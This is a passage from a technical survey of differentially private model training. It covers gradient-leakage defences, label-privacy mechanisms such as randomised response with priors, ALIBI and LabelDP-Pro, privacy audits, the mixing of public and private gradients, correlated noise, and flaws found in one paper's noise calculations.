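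The table shows results for Llama-3-8B on a set of programming tasks. Text recovery measures how much the recovered text overlaps with the true text, where 1 is a perfect match. Perplexity measures the error in predicting the next token, so lower is better.

| Defence | Text recovery | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 4.44 |
| Gaussian noise on the whole gradient sequence, ε = 10,240 | 0.56 | 4.67 |
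| Gradient Mirage, ε = 1,024 | 0.35 | 4.42 |
| Gradient Mirage, ε = 512 | 0.20 | 4.45 |

Gradient Mirage sometimes reduces model performance more than this. At ε = 512, it raised the perplexity of DeepSeek-LLM-7B on the same tasks from 4.38 to 5.30.

Only the random direction has a privacy proof. If u and v are two possible directions of the true gradient, the privacy loss is at most ε·‖u − v‖₂, so similar directions are harder to tell apart than distant ones. For a yes/no label with cross-entropy loss, the two candidate gradients point in exactly opposite directions, which are a distance of 2 apart, so the bound at ε = 512 is 1,024. A bound this large offers no meaningful protection, and it covers only one step of training.

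Much of the measured protection comes from parts of the method that have no proof. At ε = 1,024, removing the random factors raised text recovery from 0.35 to 0.71. Miao and colleagues also tested an attacker who estimates an overall scale for the gradient, but not a separate factor for each token. Estimating this scale barely improved recovery.

The client's top layers also train on the true labels without noise. Later gradients depend on those layers, so they can leak the labels. TPSL blocks this leak by adding noise to the label party's own updates. The server also receives the intermediate outputs for the text, and the survey describes attacks that combine these outputs with the gradients. Training only the top layers would avoid returning any gradients, but it would raise Llama-3-8B's perplexity to 4.83, and the server would still receive the intermediate outputs.

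## Protecting labels by other means, and what audits find

With the usual classification loss, GradPerturb amounts to training on a noisy label. Several other methods use the public features to remove some of that noise, and audits estimate how much of the label still leaks.

### When label privacy is enough

Label differential privacy keeps the features x = (x₁, …, xₙ) fixed and protects the list of labels y. A training method M satisfies it with parameters ε and δ if, for any two lists y and y′ that differ in one entry and every set S of possible outputs,

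Pr[M(x, y) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x, y′) ∈ S] + δ.

The standard example of label privacy is online advertising, where the features are known and the purchases are secret. In *Deep Learning with Label Differential Privacy*, Ghazi, Golowich and colleagues (2021) add film ratings, where a streaming service already knows what each user watched, and surveys that combine known ages with secret incomes. In *Observational Auditing of Label Privacy*, Kalemaj, Melis and colleagues (2026) give another reason to focus on labels. A company can leave a sensitive feature out of its model, but supervised training needs the labels.

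Label privacy is a poor fit when the features are sensitive too. *End-to-End Differential Privacy in Training Deep Neural Network Classifiers* (Rao, Hawkins and colleagues, 2026) studies the reverse problem, with private inputs and public labels, and mentions chest X-rays and financial transaction histories. Label privacy also does not hide that a person is in the dataset. Features can contain old labels. If "purchases last month" is a feature, adding noise to this month's labels does not protect last month's. In a language model, each token is the label at one position and part of the features at the next, so labels and features cannot be separated.

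### Randomised response with a prior

With k classes, randomised response reports the true label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + k − 1) and each other label with probability 1/(e^ε + k − 1). The two probabilities differ by a factor of e^ε, so the report satisfies pure differential privacy. Training then uses the reports in place of the labels. At ε = 1, a report is correct 23.2% of the time with 10 classes and 2.7% with 100.

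Fewer candidates would help, and often the features make most classes unlikely. Suppose a model that has not seen an image's label gives it a 60% chance of being a cat, a 30% chance of being a dog and 1.25% for each of eight other classes. Ghazi and colleagues restrict randomised response to the j most likely classes. If the true label is not among them, the method reports one of the j at random. The report is then correct with probability

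(e^ε / (e^ε + j − 1)) · (total prior probability of the j classes).

At ε = 1 this gives 60% for j = 1, 65.8% for j = 2, 52.6% for j = 3 and 23.2% for all ten classes, so the method uses j = 2. A report of "cat" has probability 0.73 if the true label is cat, 0.27 if it is dog and 0.5 otherwise, so these probabilities differ by at most a factor of e. Ghazi and colleagues prove that no other mechanism with the same ε is correct more often if the prior is accurate. An inaccurate prior makes the reports less accurate but does not weaken the privacy guarantee.

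Multi-stage training produces its own priors:

1. Split the examples into parts without looking at the labels.
2. Apply ordinary randomised response to the labels in one part and train a model on the reports.
3. Use the model's predictions as priors for the next part, and randomise its labels with those priors.
4. Train a new model on all the reports so far, and repeat for any remaining parts.

The whole run satisfies the same ε as a single report, because it uses each true label only once. The priors for an example come from its features and from other examples' noisy reports, and all the training is post-processing. Adding a second stage raised accuracy from 60.0% to 63.7% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 1, and from 21.0% to 28.7% on CIFAR-100 at ε = 3. The second stage no longer helped on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8.

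### ALIBI

Multi-stage training fixes the prior when it randomises the labels. ALIBI, a method from *Antipodes of Label Differential Privacy* (Malek, Mironov and colleagues, 2021), instead adds noise to the labels once, before training, and applies the prior afterwards, so the prior can improve throughout the run.

The noise is the usual Laplace noise of scale 2/ε on every entry of the one-hot label. At each training step, the current model's prediction p_c for class c serves as the prior, and Bayes' rule combines it with the noisy label. Their formula simplifies to

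probability of class c ∝ p_c · exp(ε · o_c),

where o_c is the noisy entry for class c, cut off at 0 and 1. Suppose the noisy label for cat, dog and horse is (1.8, −0.7, 0.4) and ε = 1. The cut-off values are (1, 0, 0.4). If the model has no preference yet, the probabilities are 52%, 19% and 29%. If the model later gives horse a 70% chance, cat 20% and dog 10%, they become 62% for horse, 32% for cat and 6% for dog.

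ALIBI trains on these probabilities instead of a single class. Its gradient is a weighted sum of the candidate gradients for all the classes, as in GradPerturb, but with weights between 0 and 1. This is also the gradient of the log-probability that the model assigns to the noisy label, so ALIBI amounts to maximum-likelihood training on noisy data. Recomputing the weights is post-processing and does not increase ε.

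On CIFAR-100, Malek and colleagues report 55.0% accuracy for ALIBI at ε = 3, against 28.7% for two-stage training. At ε = 8 the two methods are nearly equal, at 74.4% and 74.1%. The comparison may favor ALIBI, because they kept the best checkpoint of each run and did not count the privacy loss from tuning.

### LabelDP-Pro

All the methods so far randomise each label separately. This protects the labels even from the party that trains the model, but at small ε the noise overwhelms them. DP-SGD does better there because it adds noise once to a whole sum of gradients, but it also protects the features, which label privacy does not require. Ghazi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LabelDP-Pro*, start from DP-SGD and use the public features to remove part of its noise:

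1. Draw a random batch, clip its gradients, add them up with Gaussian noise and divide by the batch size.
2. Draw a second batch independently, and compute each example's gradient for every possible label.
3. Find the weighted average of these candidate gradients that lies closest to the noisy gradient, using non-negative weights that sum to 1.
4. Update the model with that average.

The true average gradient of the second batch lies among the weighted averages, and the true gradient of the first batch should be close to it. Most of the noise points in other directions, so the projection removes it. The candidate gradients depend only on the features and the current model, so the projection is post-processing. As under replace-one, the noise must be large enough to mask a change of 2C in the sum.

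The second batch keeps the first one secret. Projecting onto the first batch's own candidates could reveal which examples were in it, and the privacy gain from random batches would be lost. On MNIST at ε = 0.1, DP-SGD reached 85.6% accuracy and LabelDP-Pro reached 91.1%. A single-batch version, with enough extra noise to make up for the lost secrecy, reached only 65.9%. LabelDP-Pro's main drawback is that it is slow, because each projection takes about 200 iterations.

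### Accuracy at the same ε

The *LabelDP-Pro* experiments compare the methods on CIFAR-10, where random guessing is 10% accurate. DP-SGD and LabelDP-Pro satisfy approximate differential privacy, and the other three methods satisfy pure differential privacy.

| ε | Randomised response | Two-stage training | ALIBI | DP-SGD | LabelDP-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 9.9% | 10.1% | 16.0% |
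| 0.1 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 9.9% | 24.6% | 27.0% |
| 0.2 | 10.0% | 10.0% | 17.9% | 29.8% | 30.8% |
| 0.5 | 10.0% | 35.8% | 34.4% | 36.9% | 40.2% |
| 1 | 17.0% | 60.9% | 51.3% | 43.5% | 44.8% |

LabelDP-Pro leads up to ε = 0.5, and two-stage training is well ahead at ε = 1. The 17.0% for randomised response looks far too low, because the 2021 experiments reached 60.0% with the same mechanism at the same ε, and Kalemaj and colleagues reached 60.4%. The gap probably comes from a different network or training recipe. With a good recipe, randomised response at ε = 1 beats LabelDP-Pro by 15 points.

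On MNIST at ε = 1, Ghazi and colleagues report that LabelDP-Pro beats the best earlier label-privacy method by 11.0 points, but this comparison leaves out ALIBI, which was only 0.2 points behind.

LabelDP-Pro compares better with randomised response when each user contributes several examples, because randomised response must then divide ε among all of a user's labels. On Criteo advertising data with ten examples per user, randomised response reached an AUC of 0.605 at ε = 1, compared with 0.768 for LabelDP-Pro and 0.824 without privacy. With two examples per user and ε = 5, randomised response did slightly better than LabelDP-Pro.

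For images, the public features can matter more than the choice of mechanism. When Ghazi and colleagues pre-trained a network on the CIFAR-10 images without their labels, LabelDP-Pro reached 85.5% accuracy at ε = 0.05, and plain DP-SGD reached 85.1%. This kind of pre-training relies on altered copies of each image, such as crops, and it is unclear what would replace them for advertising data.

### BlockRR and RPWithPrior

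A prior can also be based on how common each class is overall. But if randomised response chooses only among the common classes, it never reports a rare one, and the model cannot learn it. *BlockRR* (Liu and Ding, 2026) keeps every class as a possible report and slightly favours the common ones. With six common and four rare classes at ε = 1, plain randomised response leaves any label unchanged 23.2% of the time. At its strongest setting, BlockRR leaves a common label unchanged 25.4% of the time and a rare one 19.0%.

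The effect is small, as expected from such a small change. Liu and Ding used two versions of CIFAR-10 with fewer images in four of the classes, so their figures do not belong in the table above. On the less unbalanced version at ε = 1, BlockRR reached 55.1% and plain randomised response 53.7%, with a spread of more than 2 points between runs for both. Averaged over classes, plain randomised response did better, with 46.0% against 43.3%. BlockRR had a clearer advantage over randomised response with a class prior, whose class average was 38.4%.

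RPWithPrior, from Liu and Huang (2026), in *RPWithPrior*, handles numerical labels such as prices. It chooses an interval from A₁ to A₂ that covers most labels and reports a value from that interval, widened by a distance ζ at each end. For a true label inside the interval, the density of the report is 1/γ within ζ of the truth and e^(−ε)/γ elsewhere, where

γ = 2ζ + e^(−ε)(A₂ − A₁).

For a label outside the interval, the reported value can be drawn uniformly from the widened interval. The output densities for any two labels then differ by at most a factor of e^ε. If the labels are used to choose the interval, part of ε must be reserved for that choice.

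The method avoids the huge values that Laplace noise produces. On Criteo sales of up to €400, its mean squared error at ε = 0.1 was 6,840, compared with about 472,000 for Laplace noise and 3,119 without privacy. Between ε = 0.3 and ε = 1.5, however, an older method that keeps the reports unbiased had lower errors on the same data, for example 4,631 compared with 5,743 at ε = 1.

### If the features give the label away

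Suppose a model trained with strong label privacy predicts that a user will click on an advertisement, and the user does. Anyone with the model and the user's public features could have made that prediction, and adding more noise to that user's label would not have prevented it. One could object that label privacy therefore protects people less as the model becomes more accurate.

The usual reply is that a correct guess counts as leakage only if the person's own label made it more likely. In one Criteo dataset, about 3% of advertisements lead to a click, so an observer who always guesses "no click" is right 97% of the time without any model. An attack with 97% accuracy on such data therefore does not show leakage. Kalemaj and colleagues call ignoring this baseline a common pitfall. As in Dwork's example of Mary the smoker, the right comparison is with what would have happened otherwise, which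 here means training the model without the person's label.

The reply correctly describes what the definition guarantees, but it does little to reassure someone whose features determine their label. Malek and colleagues distinguish tasks where the features determine the label, such as recognising the object in a picture, from predicting uncertain outcomes, such as a purchase. They intend label privacy mainly for uncertain outcomes, where an individual's label contains information that the features do not.

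### Audits with planted labels

An audit attacks a trained model and converts the success rate into a lower bound on ε. To keep the features from helping the attacker, Malek and colleagues planted wrong labels. They changed 1,000 training labels to random other classes and trained one model. For each changed example, the attacker then had to choose between the planted label and another random wrong one. An attacker who learns nothing from the model is right half the time. Under pure label privacy, the success rate α is at most e^ε/(1 + e^ε), so ε must be at least

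ln( α / (1 − α) ).

A success rate of 95%, for example, means that ε is at least 2.9.

The table compares ALIBI with PATE-FM in runs with similar accuracy on each dataset. PATE-FM trains many "teacher" models on separate shares of the labels. The teachers then vote, with noise added, to label a small number of examples for the final model. Every model can also learn from all the unlabelled features. The measured values are 95% confidence intervals.

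| Dataset and method | Accuracy | Proved ε | Measured ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, PATE-FM | 93.7% | 1.6 | 0.0–0.9 |
| CIFAR-10, ALIBI | 94.0% | 8.0 | 2.9–4.0 |
| CIFAR-100, PATE-FM | 69.9% | 715 | 0.4–1.0 |
| CIFAR-100, ALIBI | 71.4% | 6.3 | 2.8–3.5 |

On CIFAR-100, the method with the far worse privacy guarantee leaked less under attack. Malek and colleagues conclude that ranking methods by proved ε can favour a less private method with a tighter proof. However, the proved values hold against every attack, while a better attack could raise the measured ones.

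### Meta's observational audit

Planting wrong labels means interfering with the training data, which is costly in a large production system and can harm the model. Kalemaj and colleagues, who work at Meta, leave the training data alone and invent alternative labels afterwards:

1. Train the target model on the real data.
2. Train a reference model on separate data of the same kind, or take an earlier version of the target model.
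3. For each audited example, draw a proxy label at random according to the reference model's predicted probabilities.
4. Flip a coin, and show the attacker the features with either the real label or the proxy.
5. Let the attacker guess which it is, mainly by checking whether the target model gives the label a higher probability than the reference model does. The attacker may skip uncertain cases.
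6. Convert the number of correct guesses into a lower bound on ε at 95% confidence.

The design of this test answers the baseline objection. If the features make a label obvious, the proxy usually matches the real label, so the attacker gains nothing. If the proxies are realistic, an attacker without the target model is right half the time on every example.

The CIFAR-10 audit covered 10,000 images.

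| Method on CIFAR-10 | Measured, no privacy | Measured, proved ε = 10 | Measured, proved ε = 1 | Accuracy at ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | 2.13 | 2.02 | 0.43 | 60.4% |
| Randomised response with a prior from other data | 2.26 | 1.86 | 0.90 | 87.9% |
| PATE-FM | 2.42 | 2.22 | 0.79 | 91.3% |
| ALIBI | 2.53 | 2.18 | 0.67 | 66.9% |

For Criteo, the reference model learned from one day's clicks and the target model from the next day's. The audit covered 200,000 examples.

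| Method on Criteo | No privacy | ε = 8 | ε = 4 | ε = 2 | ε = 1 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomised response | 1.37 | 1.29 | 1.22 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.06 |
| Two-stage training | 1.52 | 1.46 | 1.24 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.06 |
| PATE | 1.60 | 1.48 | 1.28 | 0.71 | 0.59 | 0.06 |

The measured bounds are about a fifth of the proved ε at ε = 10 on CIFAR-10, and slightly less than a fifth at ε = 8 on Criteo. At ε = 1 they range from a third to nine tenths of the proved ε. But the large gap at high ε is weak evidence of extra protection, because the same attack gives bounds of only 1.4 to 2.5 for models trained without privacy, so it barely distinguishes ε = 10 from no protection. The audit did not include LabelDP-Pro, and it tested ALIBI only on CIFAR-10.

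Part of the gap comes from the definitions. The audit compares the real label with a random draw from the likely labels, while the proved ε covers a change to any other label. The measured bound is still valid for the proved guarantee, but it may miss the worst case.

Other features of the audit can raise the measured ε. Kalemaj and colleagues try many cut-offs for skipping uncertain cases and report the highest result, although fixing the cut-off in advance lowered the CIFAR-10 values only slightly. They also assume that nobody could tell proxies from real labels without the target model. This is doubtful on CIFAR-10, where a proxy that differs from the real label is usually wrong. The target model may then score the real label higher because it has learned to classify such images, without having memorised anything. The results at ε = 1 fit this explanation, since the two most accurate methods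 have the highest measured ε.

On Criteo, low measurements can simply mean that the model learned little. With randomised response at ε = 1, the model's log-loss (the average of −ln of the probability it gave to the actual outcome) was 0.362, compared with 0.130 without privacy. After randomisation, about 28% of the labels are clicks, and a model that predicted 28% for everyone would have a log-loss of 0.360. Predicting the true click rate of 3% for everyone would give 0.135, much better than the private model.

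The attacker in this audit sees only the finished model's predictions. For randomised response, the proved ε is exact for an attacker who sees the noisy labels, so the low measurements do not mean the proof is loose. The attacks on GradPerturb, which could work out the noisy labels from the gradients, came close to the limit set by the proved ε. A measured bound well above the proved ε would suggest a bug or a faulty proof.

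## Mixing noisy private gradients with public ones

The label methods use public features to remove noise. Some trainers also have complete public examples, such as records from patients who agreed to publication. The gradients of these examples need no noise, so training can combine them with the noisy gradient from confidential records:

mixed gradient = α·p + (1 − α)·h.

Here p is the noisy mean gradient of a private batch, h is the ordinary mean gradient of a public batch, and α is a weight between 0 and 1. The guarantee covers only the private records, so neighbouring datasets differ in one private record and have the same public data. Lowy, Li and colleagues (2024) call this semi-differential privacy in *Optimal Differentially Private Model Training with Public Data*.

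### Which weights are safe

Given the outputs of all earlier steps, the public gradient h depends only on public data. Mixing h with the noisy private gradient p is therefore post-processing, so the mixed gradient has the same privacy guarantee as p. This holds whether the trainer fixes the weight α in advance or computes it from public data, earlier noisy gradients or p itself. For example, α may shrink when p points away from h.

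Mixing does not strengthen the guarantee either, unless α is 0, because anyone who can compute h can undo it.

The proof fails if α depends on the raw private gradient. Suppose a program sets α = ½ when the raw gradient forms an acute angle with h, and α = 0 otherwise. If one patient's record changes whether the angle is acute, the output is exactly h on one dataset and equals h with probability zero on the other. An observer who sees h as the output knows which dataset the program used. Keeping α above 0 does not help, because if α is 0.1 or 0.9 depending on the angle, the noise is nine times as wide in one case as in the other, and the ratio of the two densities grows without limit in the tails.

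### Adding the noise after mixing

A program can also mix first and add noise afterwards. With K private examples in the batch, the mixture before noise is

(α/K)·Σᵢ clip(gᵢ) + (1 − α)·h.

If C bounds the ℓ1 norm of each private example's gradient, removing one private example changes the mixed gradient by at most αC/K in ℓ1 norm, because the public term stays the same. Laplace noise of scale αC/(Kε) on each coordinate is therefore enough. If the noise is added to p before mixing, its scale is C/(Kε), and mixing then multiplies it by α. A Laplace variable multiplied by α is a Laplace variable with α times the scale, so both orders produce the same output distribution. The same is true of Gaussian noise.

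In the earlier example with K = 1,000, C = 1 and ε = 0.1, the noise on the private mean had scale 0.01. With α = 0.4, the noise on the mixture has scale 0.004 in either order.

### When mixing reduces the error

Let V² be the expected squared distance between one example's gradient and the mean, d the number of parameters, and σ the standard deviation of the noise on each coordinate of the private sum. Let γ be the distance between the average public gradient and the average private one. Ignoring clipping bias, the expected squared error of the mixture is

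α²·A + (1 − α)²·B, with A = V²/K + dσ²/K² and B = V²/K_pub + γ²,

where K_pub is the number of public examples in the batch. The best weight is α = B/(A + B), which gives an error of AB/(A + B). This is always below both A and B, but never below half of the smaller one.

With 1,000 private and 100 public examples, 10,000 parameters, and V = σ = 1, the private gradient alone has an error of 0.011.

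| Distance γ | Error, public alone | Best α | Error at the best α | Error at α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 | 0.48 | 0.0052 | 0.0053 |
| 0.1 | 0.020 | 0.65 | 0.0071 | 0.0078 |
| 0.3 | 0.100 | 0.90 | 0.0099 | 0.0278 |

With equal weights, mixing gives a smaller error than the private gradient alone only if γ is below about 0.15. At γ = 0.3, mixing makes the error 2.5 times larger.

The best weight for one step can also be wrong for a long training run, because noise averages out over many steps and bias does not. *Private Zeroth-Order Optimization with Public Data* (Gong and Li, 2025) proves a convergence bound for a mixed method with a γ² term that longer training does not remove. A trainer who suspects a mismatch should therefore give the private gradient more weight than the one-step formula suggests. Estimating γ from the private data would also require adding noise.

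### AdaMix

AdaMix, from Golatkar, Achille and colleagues (2022), in *Mixed Differential Privacy in Computer Vision*, uses public data at almost every stage. It trains only the last layer of an image classifier, on top of a network that already learned from ImageNet, a large photo collection:

1. Train the last layer on a few public images per class.
2. At each step, set the clipping threshold to the 90th percentile of the public gradient norms.
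3. Find the main directions of the total public gradient, and project the clipped private gradients onto them.
4. Add Gaussian noise, then add the public gradient.

The threshold and the directions depend only on public data and the current weights, so they do not weaken the privacy guarantee. The method sums gradients without averaging them first, so every example counts equally before clipping. There were less than a tenth as many public images as private ones, which corresponds to an α above 0.9.

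In the ablation, starting from the publicly trained layer helped most, followed by the adaptive threshold and the projection. Golatkar and colleagues also say that training on the public images alone always beat private training on all the data. Their results support this for all six datasets at ε = 1, but for only three at ε = 3.

### Coupling

Liu, Bu and colleagues (2023), in *Coupling public and private gradient provably helps optimization*, argue that the weight should depend on the training settings. Written for the private weight α, their rule is

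α/(1 − α) = K·√( s / (K² + σ²d) ),

where s depends on the initial loss and on how sharply the loss curves. More noise or more parameters shift weight to the public gradient. With s = 1 and the settings above, α is about 0.50 for 10,000 parameters and 0.09 for 100 million. The variance formula with γ = 0 gives 0.0001 in the second case, because its weight falls with the noise variance and the Coupling rule's weight only with the standard deviation. The Coupling rule comes from a bound on convergence over a whole run, so the two need not agree, but it also ignores γ.

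Trainers rarely know s, so Liu and colleagues try several weights and use the rule to narrow the search. An earlier method, DPMD, instead lowers the weight on the private gradient along a cosine curve during training.

In the paper's experiments, Coupling beat AdaMix on every task. But AdaMix ran without the initial public training, its most useful part, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well AdaMix works as designed. One language result also looks wrong. On QNLI, training on public data alone scored 90.37% with 5% of the data public, but only 84.40% with 20%. The 90.37% also appears in the row above for another task, so it may be a copying error.

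### The weighted estimator and its limits

Lowy and colleagues first consider estimating a mean. Their estimator gives each private record weight r and divides the remaining weight equally among the public records. If every private record has norm at most C, replacing one changes the result by at most 2rC, and this bound determines how much noise they add. They choose r to minimise the variance, as in the formula above with γ = 0, and use the same estimator for gradients in training.

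The table shows one result for each method. The last task uses artificial data on which the best possible squared error is 1.

| Method and task | ε | Public data only | All data treated as private | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaMix, indoor scenes (MIT-67), 5 public images per class | 3 | 43.6% error | 43.0% error | 33.0% error |
| Coupling, CIFAR-10 with ResNet-18, 5% public | 2 | 47.2% error | 41.2% error | 34.9% error |
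| Weighted estimator, linear regression, 10% public | 2 | 3.113 | 1.170 | 1.165 |

The gain in the last row is tiny because DP-SGD also started from a model trained on the public data. Without that starting point, at ε = 4, the weighted estimator reached 1.337, compared with 1.541 for DP-SGD. As with AdaMix, much of the benefit of public data comes before private training begins. Lowy and colleagues say their method consistently outperformed the alternatives, but DP-SGD was marginally better when 75% of the data was public, at 1.0937 against 1.0946.

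They also tuned α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 without accounting for the privacy loss from tuning, and they acknowledge that the true ε of the whole experiment is higher than stated.

Their lower bounds explain why larger gains are hard to find. Suppose n_pub of n records are public and all come from the same distribution. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the squared error of a private mean estimate cannot be lower than

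min{ 1/n_pub, d/(n²ε²) + 1/n }.

The first term is the error from using only the public records, and the second is the error from treating every record as private. Mixing can improve only the constant factor in the error. In the paper's example, with 10,000 records, 80 of them public, and 100 parameters, the best weighting reduces the error by a factor of 1.98. With 10,000 records, 10,000 parameters and ε = 0.1, using 100 public records alone works about as well as using the private method on all the data.

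Similar limits apply to training with convex losses. If the public data may differ arbitrarily from the private data, it can change the worst-case rate for training loss under pure differential privacy only when there are fewer than about d/ε private records.

Golatkar and colleagues, by contrast, prove that even a small public dataset improves private training when the expected loss is strongly convex. The two results are compatible because the privacy term in Golatkar and colleagues' bound is the geometric mean of the usual public-only and private-only rates, which lies between the two and so doesn't improve on the better one. All these bounds describe worst cases, and real gradients may have structure that public data reveals.

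### Newer methods

Public data can also change the point around which gradients are clipped. *Enhancing Differentially Private Linear Regression via Public Second-Moment* (2025) compares its own method with one by Nasr and colleagues that clips each private gradient gᵢ around the mean public gradient h. Their method clips the difference gᵢ − h, adds noise, and then adds h back. If the private and public data are similar, these differences are small, so a smaller clipping threshold is enough and less noise is needed.

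PAZO, by Gong and Li, estimates private gradients from losses instead of computing them directly. It moves the model slightly forwards and backwards along a random direction and measures how each private example's loss changes. It clips these changes, averages them, adds a single noise value and multiplies the result by the direction. One version, PAZO-M, mixes this estimate with a public gradient. Another, PAZO-S, tries several public gradients and keeps the one with the lowest noisy loss on private data, adding more noise to each loss as the number of candidates grows. PAZO ran up to 16 times faster than first-order methods that use public data.

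*Differentially Private Mixing of Public Datasets Improves Private Learning* (Chen, Afonja and colleagues, 2026) presents DP-MixMin, which chooses weights for whole public datasets. It trains a small model on each public dataset, then uses DP-SGD on one part of the private data to find the best weighted average of the models' predictions. These weights set the mix of public data for pre-training, and the pre-trained model is then privately fine-tuned on the rest of the private data. Each record directly affects only one of the two private stages, so the overall ε is the larger of the two stages' values, not their sum. Choosing the weights also requires noise on only a few coordinates, one per public dataset.

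On chest X-rays, the learned mix raised the average AUC by up to 0.037 over the baselines. On the Enron emails, it reduced perplexity by up to 16%, even though less private data remained for fine-tuning.

More public data does not always help. *Differentially Private Natural Gradient Descent* (2026) uses between 50 and 5,000 public examples to estimate the shape of the loss. Extra examples reveal finer detail, but the privacy noise obscures it. Using public data only to initialise the network raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 by at most about half a percentage point. The gain was much larger in AdaMix, which trains only one layer on features that already work well.

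### When public data is sensitive or unrepresentative

Tramèr, Kamath and Carlini (2022) object in *Position* to treating everything on the web as public. People post information for a particular purpose, and others may upload it without their knowledge. Private fine-tuning does not protect such data if it was used in pre-training. Mixing gradients has the same problem at every step, because the public gradient h contains no noise.

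Pre-training is a tempting shortcut because it can greatly improve the accuracy of private models. In the cited results, private training from scratch reaches about 39% accuracy on ImageNet at ε = 8, compared with 86.8% at ε = 1 after pre-training on four billion web images.

They also question whether these gains carry over to sensitive data. Every class in CIFAR-10 also appears in ImageNet, so a model pre-trained on ImageNet has already been trained on the task. On PCam, a set of medical images, a large model trained on web data was only 59.6% accurate without fine-tuning, slightly better than guessing. The same criticism applies to the experiments with Coupling and the weighted estimator, because they split one dataset at random into public and private parts, which makes γ zero on average.

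One reply is to use better sources of public data. Tramèr and colleagues themselves suggest curated data or data whose owners have given explicit consent, and Lowy and colleagues mention volunteers and people who sell their data. But volunteers may differ from other patients, so relying on consent can increase γ. AdaMix still improved on public-only training when the public and private images came from different domains, such as paintings and photographs. Unsuitable public data reduce accuracy but do not weaken the guarantee for private records.

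Researchers don't agree on what counts as public. Lowy and colleagues list data released through a legal process as a public source and cite the Enron emails, which Chen and colleagues treat as private. Chen and colleagues use hospital images from MIMIC-CXR as public data in their X-ray experiments, although their introduction cites the same source as an example of sensitive medical records. Differential privacy protects only the records that the trainer calls private, so a person whose record is treated as public has no protection.

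### Momentum and correlated noise

Training can also mix gradients from different steps. Momentum replaces the current noisy gradient p_t with a running average:

m_t = β·m_{t−1} + (1 − β)·p_t.

Momentum is post-processing, so it doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee. With β = 0.9 and independent noise, the standard deviation of the noise in m_t eventually falls to 23% of that in p_t. But each noise vector also affects later steps, and its weights over all those steps add up to 1, so momentum spreads the noise out without reducing the total that enters the model.

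Correlated noise can reduce that total. Plain gradient descent adds up its noisy gradients, so noise at one step can partly cancel noise from earlier steps. Let row t of a table G hold the clipped gradient sum of step t, and let Z be a table of independent Gaussian noise. Training uses

G + L⁻¹Z = L⁻¹(LG + Z),

where L is a fixed, invertible matrix with zeros above the diagonal. The right-hand side shows why this is private. LG + Z is an ordinary Gaussian release, and multiplying it by L⁻¹ is post-processing. If a record enters only one step, removing it changes one row of G by at most C, and therefore changes LG by at most C times the length of one column of L. As *Correlated Noise Mechanisms for Differentially Private Learning* (2025) explains, the longest column therefore sets the noise for the whole sequence.

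For example, let the noise at step t be z_t − 0.9·z_{t−1}. The columns of L then contain 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, with a length of up to 2.29, so each z_t needs a standard deviation 2.29 times that of independent noise. Each gradient is noisier, but most of the noise cancels when the gradients are summed. After 1,000 steps, the sum has a noise variance of about 58, compared with 1,000 for independent noise with the same guarantee.

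Later gradients depend on earlier noisy outputs, but the monograph proves that the Gaussian guarantee still holds for the whole sequence, because row t of LG uses only gradients up to step t. If training uses a record several times, the sensitivity must account for all the rows that record affects. *DP-λCGD* (2026) computes this sensitivity assuming a minimum gap between uses of the same record, and its basic calculation leaves out the benefit of random batches. A changing learning rate alters the relevant sums, so *Learning Rate Scheduling with Matrix Factorization for Private Training* (2025) accounts for the schedule when choosing the matrix.

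## How the guarantee is lost in proofs and in code

Every method so far depends on a valid upper limit on sensitivity, noise with the intended distribution, a correct proof, and accounting that includes every use of the private data. Training runs normally even if one of these is wrong, and a model trained with too little noise just looks more accurate.

### Sensitivity taken from the gradient at hand

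In *Risk Assessment and Security Analysis of Large Language Models*, Zhang, Lyu and Li (2025) propose a defence that adds both Gaussian and Laplace noise to a language model's gradients. They define sensitivity correctly, as the largest difference between results on neighbouring datasets, but for gradients they use the gap between the largest and smallest entries of the current gradient. That gap measures how much the entries of one gradient differ from each other, not how much one person's data can change the gradient. A gradient with the same value in every entry has a gap of zero and would get no Laplace noise.

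The hospital patient from earlier has the gradient (−0.15, 0.24, −0.30) if they returned and (0.35, −0.56, 0.70) if they did not. The gaps between the largest and smallest coordinates are 0.54 and 1.26, which are also the noise scales at ε = 1. Both are too small, because changing the label moves the gradient by 2.3 in ℓ1 norm. The noise scale also depends on the label, so the ratio of the two densities grows without limit far from zero. The rule therefore does not satisfy pure differential privacy for any finite ε.

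The paper's formula for Gaussian noise, σ = √(2 ln(1.25/δ)/ε), leaves out the sensitivity and wrongly puts ε under the square root. The paper's reported numbers are also inconsistent with its formulas. Sensitivities of 0.05 to 0.15 at ε = 0.5 give Laplace scales of 0.1 to 0.3, but the paper reports 0.03 to 0.1. Under the paper's Gaussian formula, the reported σ of 1.24 at ε = 0.5 would require a δ of about 0.85.

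The fix is to clip each example's gradient at a fixed threshold and scale the noise to that threshold. Zhang and colleagues clip, but they compute the threshold from the losses on the training data. Noise scaled to this threshold could reveal information about those losses, and noise at any other scale might be too small for the largest gradient the threshold allows.

### A second layer of noise

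Suppose a trainer scales the Gaussian noise correctly for parameters ε₁ and δ, scales the Laplace noise correctly for ε₂, and publishes only the sum of the gradient and both noise terms. The output satisfies pure differential privacy with ε₂, because adding the Gaussian noise can be treated as post-processing of the gradient with Laplace noise. It also satisfies approximate differential privacy with ε₁ and δ, since the order of the two additions can be reversed. We do not add ε₁ and ε₂, because the observer sees only one output.

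Zhang and colleagues divide ε = 0.5 into 0.3 for the Gaussian noise and 0.2 for the Laplace noise. With correct scaling, the Laplace noise alone would already give ε = 0.2. For a single number with sensitivity 1, the Laplace noise has a variance of 50, and the Gaussian noise adds another 261 at δ = 10⁻⁵. As with two rounds of Laplace noise, the added noise does not improve the pure guarantee, which stays at 0.2. The approximate guarantee may improve, but probably not by much, since even purely Gaussian noise with the same total variance gives only ε ≈ 0.18 at δ = 10⁻⁵.

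Adding a second layer of noise can also weaken the first layer's guarantee if the second layer's scale is computed from the raw gradient, as in this paper, because the addition is then not post-processing. Computing the scale from the noisy gradient would be safe.

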